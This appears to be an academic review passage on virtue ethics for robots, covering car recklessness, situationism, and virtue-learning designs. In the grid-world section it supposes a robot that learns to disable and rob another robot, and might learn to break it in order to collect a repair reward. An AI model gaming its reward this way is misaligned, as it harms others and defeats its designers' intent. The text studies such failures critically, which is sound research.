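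The third link concerns which plans the car considers. The reckless car generates a plan to squeeze past the cyclist before the bend, finds that it saves six seconds and ranks it first. The considerate car does not generate that plan. McDowell says that a virtuous person's reason for acting can "silence" competing reasons. When a brave person sees that somebody needs rescuing, the danger is at that moment no reason to run away, so they do not weigh it against the rescue. Someone who has to overcome the temptation to run shows self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue.

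McDowell's idea was about reasons, but it also applies to a robot's plans. A permitted set removes forbidden actions after the robot has listed them, whereas a virtue concept could shorten the list beforehand. This saves time but could also hide the best option. If a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, the safest move might be onto an empty pavement, which a considerate car would normally never list. Slow review should therefore search a wider range of plans than the car does while driving, and look for cases in which a silenced plan would have been better.

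Finally, a concept can affect how the car carries out an action. Both cars stop for the old man, as the law requires. From 50 kilometres an hour, the considerate car starts braking 30 metres away and takes about 4.3 seconds to stop, so the man can see early that it is giving way. The reckless car waits until it is 14 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can and stops in 2 seconds, by which time the man may well have stepped back. Kuipers described similar behaviour when he wrote that a car earns trust by signalling its intentions, taking turns and deferring to others when appropriate. He expected people to accept slightly more conservative driving in return for much greater safety.

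### Forty blind openings out of fifty

A passenger could ride in a reckless car for a whole journey without seeing it break a rule, so a reviewer needs a longer record to judge the car fairly.

Suppose that a child coming out of a driveway would appear 8 metres ahead of the car. If the car brakes instantly, as hard as in the earlier examples, it can stop in that distance from about 38 kilometres an hour. The car's record shows that it passed 50 of these blind openings, 10 at 35 kilometres an hour and 40 at 45, all below the speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. If a child had come out at any of those 40, the car would have hit the child at about 24 kilometres an hour.

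There was no child. If one steps out at one opening in 10,000, the chance of meeting a child at any of the 40 is about 0.4%, so reviewing the results would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong. Nor would checking for broken rules, since the car never exceeded the limit. Slowing to 35 for the last 20 metres before each opening would have added only about 18 seconds in total to the 40 fast passes, ignoring the time needed to change speed. The pattern is reckless because the car repeatedly exposed people to serious danger to save so little time.

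Arnold and Scheutz point out in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid interpretation of a norm often misses its spirit. The car followed the speed limit literally but did not serve one of the limit's main purposes.

Adding a rule that forbids the car to pass any blind opening too fast to stop in time would be a great improvement, but a strict version would also forbid sensible driving. Slowing down may be dangerous with a lorry close behind, and the opening may lead to a locked yard. A careful car will sometimes have a good reason to pass quickly, so one fast pass is weak evidence of recklessness.

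To see how weak, suppose that careful cars pass 10% of openings too fast, all for good reasons, that reckless cars pass 80% too fast, and that one car in 20 is reckless. After one fast pass, the probability that the car is reckless is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

It is still probably a careful car. A second fast pass raises the probability to about 77%, if the two passes are independent. A careful car would almost never produce 40 out of 50.

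| | Rule applied to one moment | Concept applied to a history |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The car's speed and the limit at one opening | Speeds, risks and excuses at 50 openings |
| Verdict | Permitted, on all 50 occasions | Reckless |
| When the robot can use it | While driving | During review |
| Typical mistake | It misses a pattern of small risks | It blames the car for its circumstances |

The engineer could also write a rule about the car's history, such as "pass no more than 10 openings in 50 too fast". That rule would catch this car but miss one that slowed at every opening and drove a metre behind cyclists. The concept of recklessness covers both because each car puts others in serious danger for a small gain. The car can't reach that verdict in time to use it at the next opening, so the verdict has to change its later perception, goals, plans and actions. After the review, the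 car could start looking for gaps, adopt the goal of being able to stop, discard plans that depend on nobody being there, and approach more slowly.

### Character and circumstances

The calculation assumed that the fast passes were independent. If instead all 40 happened when the passenger had chosen a "hurry" setting, and the 10 slow passes happened on the other journeys, the setting would explain the record better than the car's character does.

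The philosopher John Doris raised a similar problem about people. Drawing on experiments in social psychology, he argued that conduct depends much more on circumstances, often minor ones such as being in a hurry, than on broad traits such as compassion. Philosophers call this the *situationist* objection to virtue ethics. If it is right, words such as "considerate" are less useful for predicting what people will do than we think, and a robot that learns by imitating people may copy conduct that resulted from a good mood or spare time rather than from good character.

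Govindarajulu and colleagues list several conditions for a virtue, taken from the philosopher Mark Alfano. An agent that has a virtue now should, other things being equal, still have it later. It should respond to the same kind of reason in most contexts. The virtue should also help to explain and predict what the agent does. Situationists doubt that most people meet these conditions. Govindarajulu and colleagues think that robots that met them might be easier for people to understand than robots built around duties or consequences, but they offer this as a motivation for their work, not a finding.

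Machines are not automatically more consistent than people. The vision-language models that changed their moral choices when a dilemma was shown as a picture badly failed the condition about contexts, and a software update could suddenly end a robot's good conduct. But engineers can test a robot in ways they cannot test a person. They can put the same car on the same simulated street a thousand times, changing only the weather, the passenger's deadline or the vehicle behind. If the car slows for blind openings in all these variations, calling it considerate is a well-supported prediction of how it will drive.

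If the car slows only when nobody is in a hurry, the reviewer should use a narrower description, such as "reckless when hurried". Doris allowed for narrow traits of this kind. The narrower description also makes it obvious that the repair is to change what the hurry setting can do. So for robots the situationist objection is mainly a warning against overly broad labels, and a reviewer can meet it by checking the circumstances before attributing the fault to the whole machine.

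### Learning what counts as reckless

To learn such a concept, the car needs labelled examples, which are much harder to get than examples for a rule. Fifty openings give 50 cases for learning a rule about speed, but only one example of a pattern. A thousand labelled patterns of this length would require 50,000 openings, along with people willing to judge whole records. Kuipers noted that a good approximation to the boundary between right and wrong requires many cases and correct labels. Correct labels are also harder to get for patterns, because one person may call a driver considerate and another may call the same driver timid.

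Berberich and Diepold suggest that a machine could learn to value moral conduct through feedback from other people's reactions, reflection on its own past actions, and observation of moral exemplars. Other people's reactions are nearly useless for learning how to approach blind openings, because usually nobody is there to react. The car would have to rely on reflection and on watching drivers who slow down for an empty driveway.

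A robot's concept of recklessness also needs features that carry over to new settings. If a self-driving car learns that recklessness means driving past driveways at 45 kilometres an hour, the concept is no use to a hospital robot that pushes laundry trolleys past open doors. More general features would transfer better, such as how badly the robot could hurt someone, how likely that is, and what it gains by taking the risk.

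Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, warns against expecting virtues to transfer too readily between machines. He thinks a machine's virtues depend on its role, so a companion robot for elderly people should not have the same ones as a self-driving car. He also observes that a car with faulty brakes can't avoid some collisions, whatever its control system does. "Reckless" may still apply to both the robot and the car, but each would need examples of recklessness from its own work.

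The deepest objection is that nobody can write down what virtue requires. McDowell argues that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, following it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. This *uncodifiability* of virtue doesn't show that machines can't be virtuous. Some people have concluded that it does, because machines follow rules and virtuous people do not, but the rules that run a neural network describe arithmetic, and none of them needs to be a moral principle. Stenseke is hopeful about such networks because they can learn context-sensitive patterns without general rules.

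McDowell's argument raises a harder problem for how a robot would learn these concepts. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is taught to add 2, continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote before that was consistent with understanding the instruction. Similarly, a car's classifications could match people's on a thousand records, and the car could then apply "reckless" absurdly to the next one. McDowell thinks people can learn from a few examples because they share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of which things are similar. A robot starts without most of this. It may pick some of it up from large amounts of human writing and video, but its designers can't assume that it will, so they have to test the concept on unfamiliar situations and keep correcting it after the robot is in use.

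### Can people trace the decision?

In *Feats without Heroes* (2016), Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold argue that designers should ask what the best action is, not which virtues a robot should have. They want the robot's decisions to be explicit enough for people to follow and assess. Each of their norms states that an action or state of affairs is, or is not, obligatory or permitted in a certain context.

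In one of their examples, a robot is repairing a road when a girl runs out after a bouncing ball, and an approaching car can't stop in time. A human worker who jumped in front of the car would be a hero. The robot has no family and may have nothing to lose but its hardware, so stopping the car with its body may simply be the best thing to do. Calling the robot brave would add nothing and might encourage people to treat it with too much awe.

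Scheutz and Arnold are persuasive about emergencies like this one, where the outcome depends on a single action. Their approach handles the 50 openings less well, because someone who assesses each pass separately may find no action to object to. Their format allows them to add norms about lasting states, but somebody would first have to recognise the pattern those norms should cover.

Kuipers described Scheutz and Arnold as grounding robot ethics in deontology and utilitarianism, which made the disagreement sound larger than it is. They call their approach neither simply deontic nor consequentialist, and they accept that a robot may need extended machine learning to learn a culture's moral expectations. A robot could satisfy much of their demand by using virtue concepts only in slow review and attaching the evidence to each verdict. For the reckless car, that evidence would include the 40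 speeds, any excuses the review considered, similar records that people had labelled, and the proposed change to the car's goals or rules. At the next opening, the car would follow an explicit rule that anyone could look up.

Perception is the hardest of the four links to trace, because a car that does not detect openings between vans will not record them. To count the 50 openings, the reviewer needs the original camera footage, a good map or a second program that detects what the car's own program misses.

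## Attempts to build machines that learn virtues

Since 2018, several researchers have tried to work out how a machine could learn a virtue, a question Kuipers left open. Some wrote and ran programs, while others only described how a program would work.

A well-practised behaviour can easily be mistaken for a virtue. Suppose engineers reward a care robot whenever it picks up something a resident has dropped. It may then do this reliably in other homes, with keys, glasses and walking sticks. But if a resident recovering from a stroke is practising picking up her own stick, a kind carer would leave it on the floor and stay close in case she fell. A *transfer test* for a learned virtue therefore puts the robot in a new setting where the virtuous action differs from the one it practised.

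### VirtuosA's competing modules

VirtuosA, short for "virtuous algorithm", is a design for a robot that learns virtues from a mentor. *The Anatomy of moral agency* (Crook and Corneli, 2021) bases the design on the work of Dallas Willard, a Christian philosopher who divided the self into choice, thought, feeling, body, social context and a soul that integrates the rest. Crook and Corneli treat virtue as habit and expect moral choices, repeated often enough, to become "compiled" into character. Kuipers used the same word in 2016 for turning slow reasoning into fast rules.

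Seven modules compete to influence what the robot does.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Automatic thoughts | Brings up goals that have usually followed the present one |
| Automatic actions | Supplies practised actions for reaching a goal |
| Social attachment | Draws the robot towards other agents or away from them |
| Thought centre | Works out further steps by reasoning |
| Emotion centre | Marks each idea as good or bad according to its immediate reward |
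| Reward centre | Estimates each idea's long-term reward |
| Executive centre | Holds attention on ideas that fit the robot's values, which come from outside it |

The modules put ideas (goals or actions) into a shared working memory. Each module has a weight that affects the starting activation of the ideas it produces. An idea's activation then fades unless a module holds attention on the idea, which raises its activation again. If no module is holding attention, attention moves to the idea with the highest activation.

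Suppose, with invented numbers, that a habit puts "rob the other robot" into memory with an activation of 0.8, and social attachment adds "repair the other robot" with 0.4. Robbery loses a tenth of its activation every cycle, while the executive centre keeps attention on repair and adds its own weight to its activation. If that weight is 0.2, repair overtakes robbery in the second cycle. If it is 0.05, repair doesn't overtake robbery until the fourth, by which time the robot may already have acted. Crook and Corneli compare a low executive weight to being weak-willed.

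The weights also change over long periods. A module gains influence according to how often the robot takes the actions it suggests, regardless of whether those actions are right. A robot that commits many robberies will therefore strengthen the modules that suggest them, which makes this a questionable way to build good character.

### How the robot learns to rob and then to repair

Crook and Corneli illustrate the design with a building site drawn as a 9-by-9 grid. Robots collect supplies from one point and earn a reward for taking them to their own delivery points.

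A mentor robot, M, which a person may control remotely, shows a new robot, R1, how to do the job. R1 gets a small reward for being next to M and larger rewards from the tasks it learns there. It becomes attached to M, follows it and copies it.

When M leaves, R1 explores by trial and error. Another robot, R2, starts work on the site. R1 discovers that if it bumps into R2 hard enough to disable it for a while, it can take R2's supplies and deliver them as its own. This is quicker than waiting for new supplies, and a disabled R2 cannot compete for the next load. R1 repeats this until it becomes a habit.

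M comes back just after another robbery. R1 follows M and watches it collect supplies, repair R2 and hand the supplies over so that R2 can make its delivery. R1 imagines doing the same. As M repeats the example, R1 comes to expect more reward from repairing R2 and grows more attached to it, while its plans for robbery fade. At first R1 still follows its old habit, but eventually it repairs R2.

This scenario is hypothetical. Crook and Corneli suggest software for each module, such as a standard reinforcement-learning method for the reward centre, but they do not report running VirtuosA. They note that other researchers have built programs for similar grid worlds, so somebody could probably build this one. The scenario does not show how many examples R1 would need before giving up robbery, or whether it would do so at all.

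Even if R1 worked as described, it might not have learned kindness. It repairs R2 because it now expects a reward for doing so, and it can only collect that reward when R2 is broken. A reinforcement learner could therefore discover that the best plan is to knock R2 over and then repair it, and the robberies began with a similar discovery.

Crook and Corneli assume that R1's habits will generalise, so that it can be kind in other contexts. A transfer test could check this with 20 unfamiliar scenes, each offering two actions. In half of them, the kind action would be to repair R2. In the other half, it would be something else, such as moving out of a gap that R2 needs to pass through, or leaving R2 switched off because a technician is working on it. A robot that always repaired R2 would choose correctly in 10 scenes, and one that guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

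Before the test, the engineers should check that R1 knows how to move aside and can detect that R2 is stuck. Otherwise R1 might fail only because it lacked one of these abilities. They should also give the same test to a comparison robot trained with a direct reward for repairs and no mentor. If that robot did equally well, R1's success would not be evidence that the mentor's example had taught it more than a direct reward would have.

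### Virtues as traits that serve a goal

In VirtuosA, R1's good habits come from its mentor. Stenseke's 2021 framework does not need a mentor because it defines virtues by what they achieve. A designer gives the agent a goal or value to increase, such as the praise it receives or the food it gives away. Stenseke calls this goal the agent's eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. Virtues are the traits that help the agent achieve this goal.

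In the simplest version, each virtue is a single artificial neuron. It receives a number x describing the situation and tells the agent to act if

w × x + b > 0

where w and b are numbers and training adjusts w. Suppose x is 1 when somebody is calling for help from the water, b is 0 and the agent's courage weight w is −0.2, so it stays on the bank. Its score falls, and training raises w by 0.1. After three such failures w is 0.1, and the next time the agent goes in. If w rises too far, the agent may become reckless, which makes courage a balance between two vices, as Aristotle thought. More complicated situations need a larger network for each virtue.

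A separate network classifies the situation and sends it to the right virtue, for example to courage instead of honesty. After the agent acts, another network classifies the outcome, and the change in the score determines whether training strengthens or weakens the response. If two virtues conflict, the agent can follow the stronger one, follow a fixed ranking, or learn from labelled examples which virtue suits which situation.

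Stenseke presented this as a framework for others to implement, but later placed a population of such agents in a simulated world called BridgeWorld, as described in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022). The agents faced a tragedy of the commons, which is like the Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, so they had to balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper. Stenseke reports that they learned to handle these cooperation problems and describes the work as the first experimental implementation of moral agents based only on virtue ethics.

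The agents' cooperation in BridgeWorld shows that networks labelled as virtues can learn useful behaviour from a score. Showing that the agents had become generous would require a different world. Suppose they had learned to share food, and then moved to a place where the food made their neighbours ill. A generous agent that knew this would stop sharing food and look for another way to help. An agent that had only learned that giving raises its score would keep giving until a falling score retrained it.

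The definition of virtue causes a more basic problem. Stenseke's example of a selfish goal is to possess as much of a resource as possible, which an agent might achieve by begging or stealing. A talent for theft would then count as a virtue in that agent. He leaves the choice of goal to developers, so the agents can be no better than the goal they receive. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi also study learning agents that pursue predefined goals in problems of cooperation, but they more plainly call those goals moral rewards.

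Stenseke anticipated the objection that his model is just consequentialism with an extra layer. He replied that although consequences drive the training, the agent acts from its dispositions. This distinguishes it from a machine that calculates every result before acting. But any trained habit works this way, so the reply does not show how a virtue differs from a behaviour that happened to be rewarded.

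### Honesty in a small marketplace

Govindarajulu and colleagues define virtue in formal logic, starting from people the learner admires. They follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who compares words for virtues to the word "water". People used that word correctly long before they knew any chemistry, because they could point to water. On this view, people can learn what honesty is in the same way, by pointing to honest people and studying them.

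The definitions build on one another:

1. A learner **admires** another agent's past action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action had good results overall.
2. The other agent becomes an **exemplar** for the learner after it has earned the learner's admiration a set number of times.
3. An agent has a **trait** if it has done the same type of thing in enough situations of the same type.
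4. The learner **adopts** a trait when it believes that an exemplar has it.
5. An agent is **virtuous** if enough others treat it as an exemplar, and a **virtue** is a trait that enough virtuous agents share.

The program assigns a value to each state of the world to work out whether an action had good results. It adds the values of the states that the action brings about and subtracts those of the states it ends, at every moment up to a chosen limit. Stenseke objects that this makes the account consequentialist, since the learner can only admire actions with good results. It would not admire someone who told the truth at great personal sacrifice but achieved nothing by it.

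The program learns by generalising. If an exemplar is honest with Jack and Jill, the program infers that the exemplar is honest with everybody. This takes very few examples, but it can easily go too far. For example, the program could conclude from two honest conversations in a shop that it should tell a violent man where his wife is hiding.

Govindarajulu and colleagues ran a small simulation of their account in which sellers in a marketplace describe their goods as new or old, either truthfully or falsely. A second seller learns a form of honesty by observing the first correctly describe one new item and one old item. When asked about a different item, the second seller answers correctly. The program took 3.6 seconds.

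This system learned something from another agent and applied it to a new object. But the new question required the same action as the old ones, so it tested how widely the seller applied the rule, not whether the seller had become honest. In a transfer test, the buyer could ask nothing, and the seller could notice a crack that the buyer had missed. An honest seller might point out the crack, but this one had only learned to answer questions. The researchers also supplied the exemplar as input, so the simulation omitted the stage in which a learner decides whom to admire.

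The second seller has learned to tell the truth only when it also believes that doing so has positive value, a condition that matters outside the simulation. If the truth about an old item would lose a sale, and the value function counts only the seller's income, the trait no longer leads the seller to be honest. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the source of these values among their unanswered questions.

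### Choosing between one's own needs and another's

*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) proposes giving agents virtues without having them learn. The designer does the moral thinking and supplies a set of preferences, which the agent uses to choose between competing reasons for action. Bench-Capon asks only that the agent behave as an ethical person would.

The preferences use the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ranking of human needs, which runs from food and shelter at level 1, through safety, belonging and esteem, to personal fulfilment at level 5. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher-level need before somebody else's more basic one, and altruistic if it puts the other's more basic need first. If it gives up a basic need so that somebody else can satisfy a higher one, it is making a sacrifice, which Bench-Capon thinks ethics does not demand.

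He applies this to the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can either play or work to store food. In winter, an agent that worked has spare food and can either hold a feast or feed an agent that played and will otherwise starve. Playing in summer satisfies a level 5 need but risks hunger later, so a prudent and responsible agent works. In winter, the feast would meet the worker's level 3 need for company, while the food would meet the starving agent's level 1 need. On these facts alone, an altruistic worker gives up the feast to feed the other agent.

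But the worker should also consider why the other has no food. If the two had agreed to take turns working, keeping the promise is a further reason to share. If the grasshopper simply expected others to support it, justice is a reason to refuse, tolerance is a reason to help this once, and mercy is a reason to forgive the debt. Bench-Capon's method therefore leads to different actions in different circumstances without a new rule for each.

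Transfer tests are designed to detect this kind of flexibility, but here it comes from the designer's preferences and the agent has learned nothing. It also depends on somebody classifying the needs correctly. A care robot that followed Maslow's order would put a resident's health before her independence, because he ranks independence with esteem at level 4. Many residents would object to that, and they might want different robots to weigh health and independence differently.

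### A medicine reminder with an adjustable character

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin describe a simulated robot they built with such an adjustment. The robot has to remind an elderly resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, leave a record for the care worker to read later, or remind her again.

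The robot has two embedded rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It may break a rule for somebody's benefit, which the researchers call *pro-social rule bending*. It consults the three most similar cases in a store that contains the opinions of one practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. Its character consists of three settings chosen by hand: how much it values the resident's autonomy, how much it values her wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

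Character alone cannot override a rule. If an action breaks one, the practitioner's opinions must support it. The robot then checks whether the action does enough for the value behind those opinions without costing too much of the other, and whether its risk is acceptable. With a risk setting of r, from 0 to 10, the limit is

(e^(r/4.17) − 1) / 10

which gives 0 at the lowest setting, about 0.23 in the middle and 1 at the top. The settings can also work in the other direction and stop an action that the rules allow, if the practitioner advised against it.

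Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases. The medicine was a painkiller, a blood pressure drug or insulin, and the resident had missed either no doses or two doses. In every run, she kept postponing and acknowledging reminders and never took the medicine.

| Case | Autonomy, very low risk | Autonomy, high risk | Moderate | Wellbeing, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, no missed doses | Keeps reminding | Records it after more reminders | Records it after more reminders | Alerts after another reminder |
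| Painkiller, two missed | Keeps reminding | Records it after another reminder | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Blood pressure drug, no missed doses | Alerts after more reminders | Alerts after more reminders | Alerts after more reminders | Alerts at once |
| The other three cases | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

The settings affected what the robot did only when the danger was small, because the practitioner agreed with the rule about reporting when the danger was serious. That is a sensible safeguard. But in the second case, the moderate robot got stuck reminding her, because it judged that making a record did too little for her wellbeing and that calling the care worker took away too much of her autonomy.

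Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1, and the only score below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot's endless reminders. The average was 4.5 in the three cases where every robot alerted the care worker at once, and 3.7 in the others, where character made a difference.

The ratings are hard to interpret as a measure of good conduct because the ethicists knew each robot's character and took it into account. When all four robots raised the alarm over two missed doses of the blood pressure drug, one ethicist gave the wellbeing robot 5 and the two robots most devoted to autonomy only 3. The ethicist had expected those two to act more in character, even against the expert's opinion. A robot with a bad character could therefore score well by acting in character.

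The experiment did not test transfer either, because the practitioner's opinions already covered its situations and the robot always had the same few options. If the resident wanted to go for a walk in icy weather, the robot could not use a high autonomy setting to choose a response until somebody had decided how much autonomy each possible response would give her. The robot applied a carer's judgements and a designer's settings without learning respect for autonomy from them.

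The settings also limit how finely the robot can respond. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that no combination of settings would make it lenient about a missed blood pressure tablet but strict about a missed painkiller. A good carer might want this for a resident whose first sign of confusion had previously been refusing painkillers.

### Who chooses the exemplars

In most of these designs, the developers choose whom the machine learns from, such as the mentor on the building site, the honest seller or the experienced carer. Stenseke notes that people can disagree seriously about who is virtuous, and that relying on developers raises the question of what makes an engineer virtuous.

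The learner could choose for itself whom to copy, but the proposed methods are not very reassuring. Choosing by admiration would favour popular agents. Stenseke instead proposes that an agent copy another that has the same goal and a higher score. He recognises that the other agent may just have been lucky, and suggests requiring a score too high for luck to be a likely explanation. An agent that reached such a score by cheating would still qualify. The method also works only among artificial agents, because people have no formally defined goal with a score that a machine could read.

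R1's attachment to its mentor, M, has the same weakness. It grew because staying near M was rewarding and M taught R1 profitable tasks. R1 might have become even more attached to a mentor that taught it to rob, because robbing would have been more profitable. Only the outside values in the executive centre could have counted against such a mentor.

Good mentors have faults too, and a learner may copy them. In the formal account of Govindarajulu and colleagues, the learner may adopt any trait it believes an exemplar has, including traits unrelated to why it admires the exemplar. If the honest seller also interrupts every customer, the second seller will learn to interrupt. A designer could restrict copying to the type of action the learner admired. The learner would then need to recognise which features of the action mattered, since the seller may have interrupted customers to tell them the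 truth.

Behaviour alone often leaves the mentor's reasons unclear. M may repair R2 out of concern for it or because the site needs more deliveries. Berberich and Diepold suggest *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches an agent's behaviour and estimates the rewards that would explain it. But both reasons fit everything R1 saw on the building site. They would lead to different behaviour if R2 broke down after its last delivery, when repairing it would no longer help the site.

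Using several mentors would filter out uncommon faults, but not common ones. Suppose a robot has five mentors and copies only what at least three of them do. If each has a 20% chance of having a particular fault, independently of the others, the robot has about a 6% chance of picking it up. If each has an 80% chance, the robot's chance rises to about 94%. A car that learned from five local drivers this way would probably avoid one driver's habit of braking late, but would almost certainly learn to speed if nearly everyone in town did.

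The philosopher William Bauer has argued that agents that learn by imitation will be only as virtuous as those they imitate and may miss widely accepted principles. Explicit rules against speeding or discrimination would help with faults that most mentors share. The elder-care robot has rules of this kind, but it can set them aside when its character and its expert's opinions agree. An expert who was careless about reporting missed medicine could therefore teach the robot to ignore the rule meant to prevent such carelessness.
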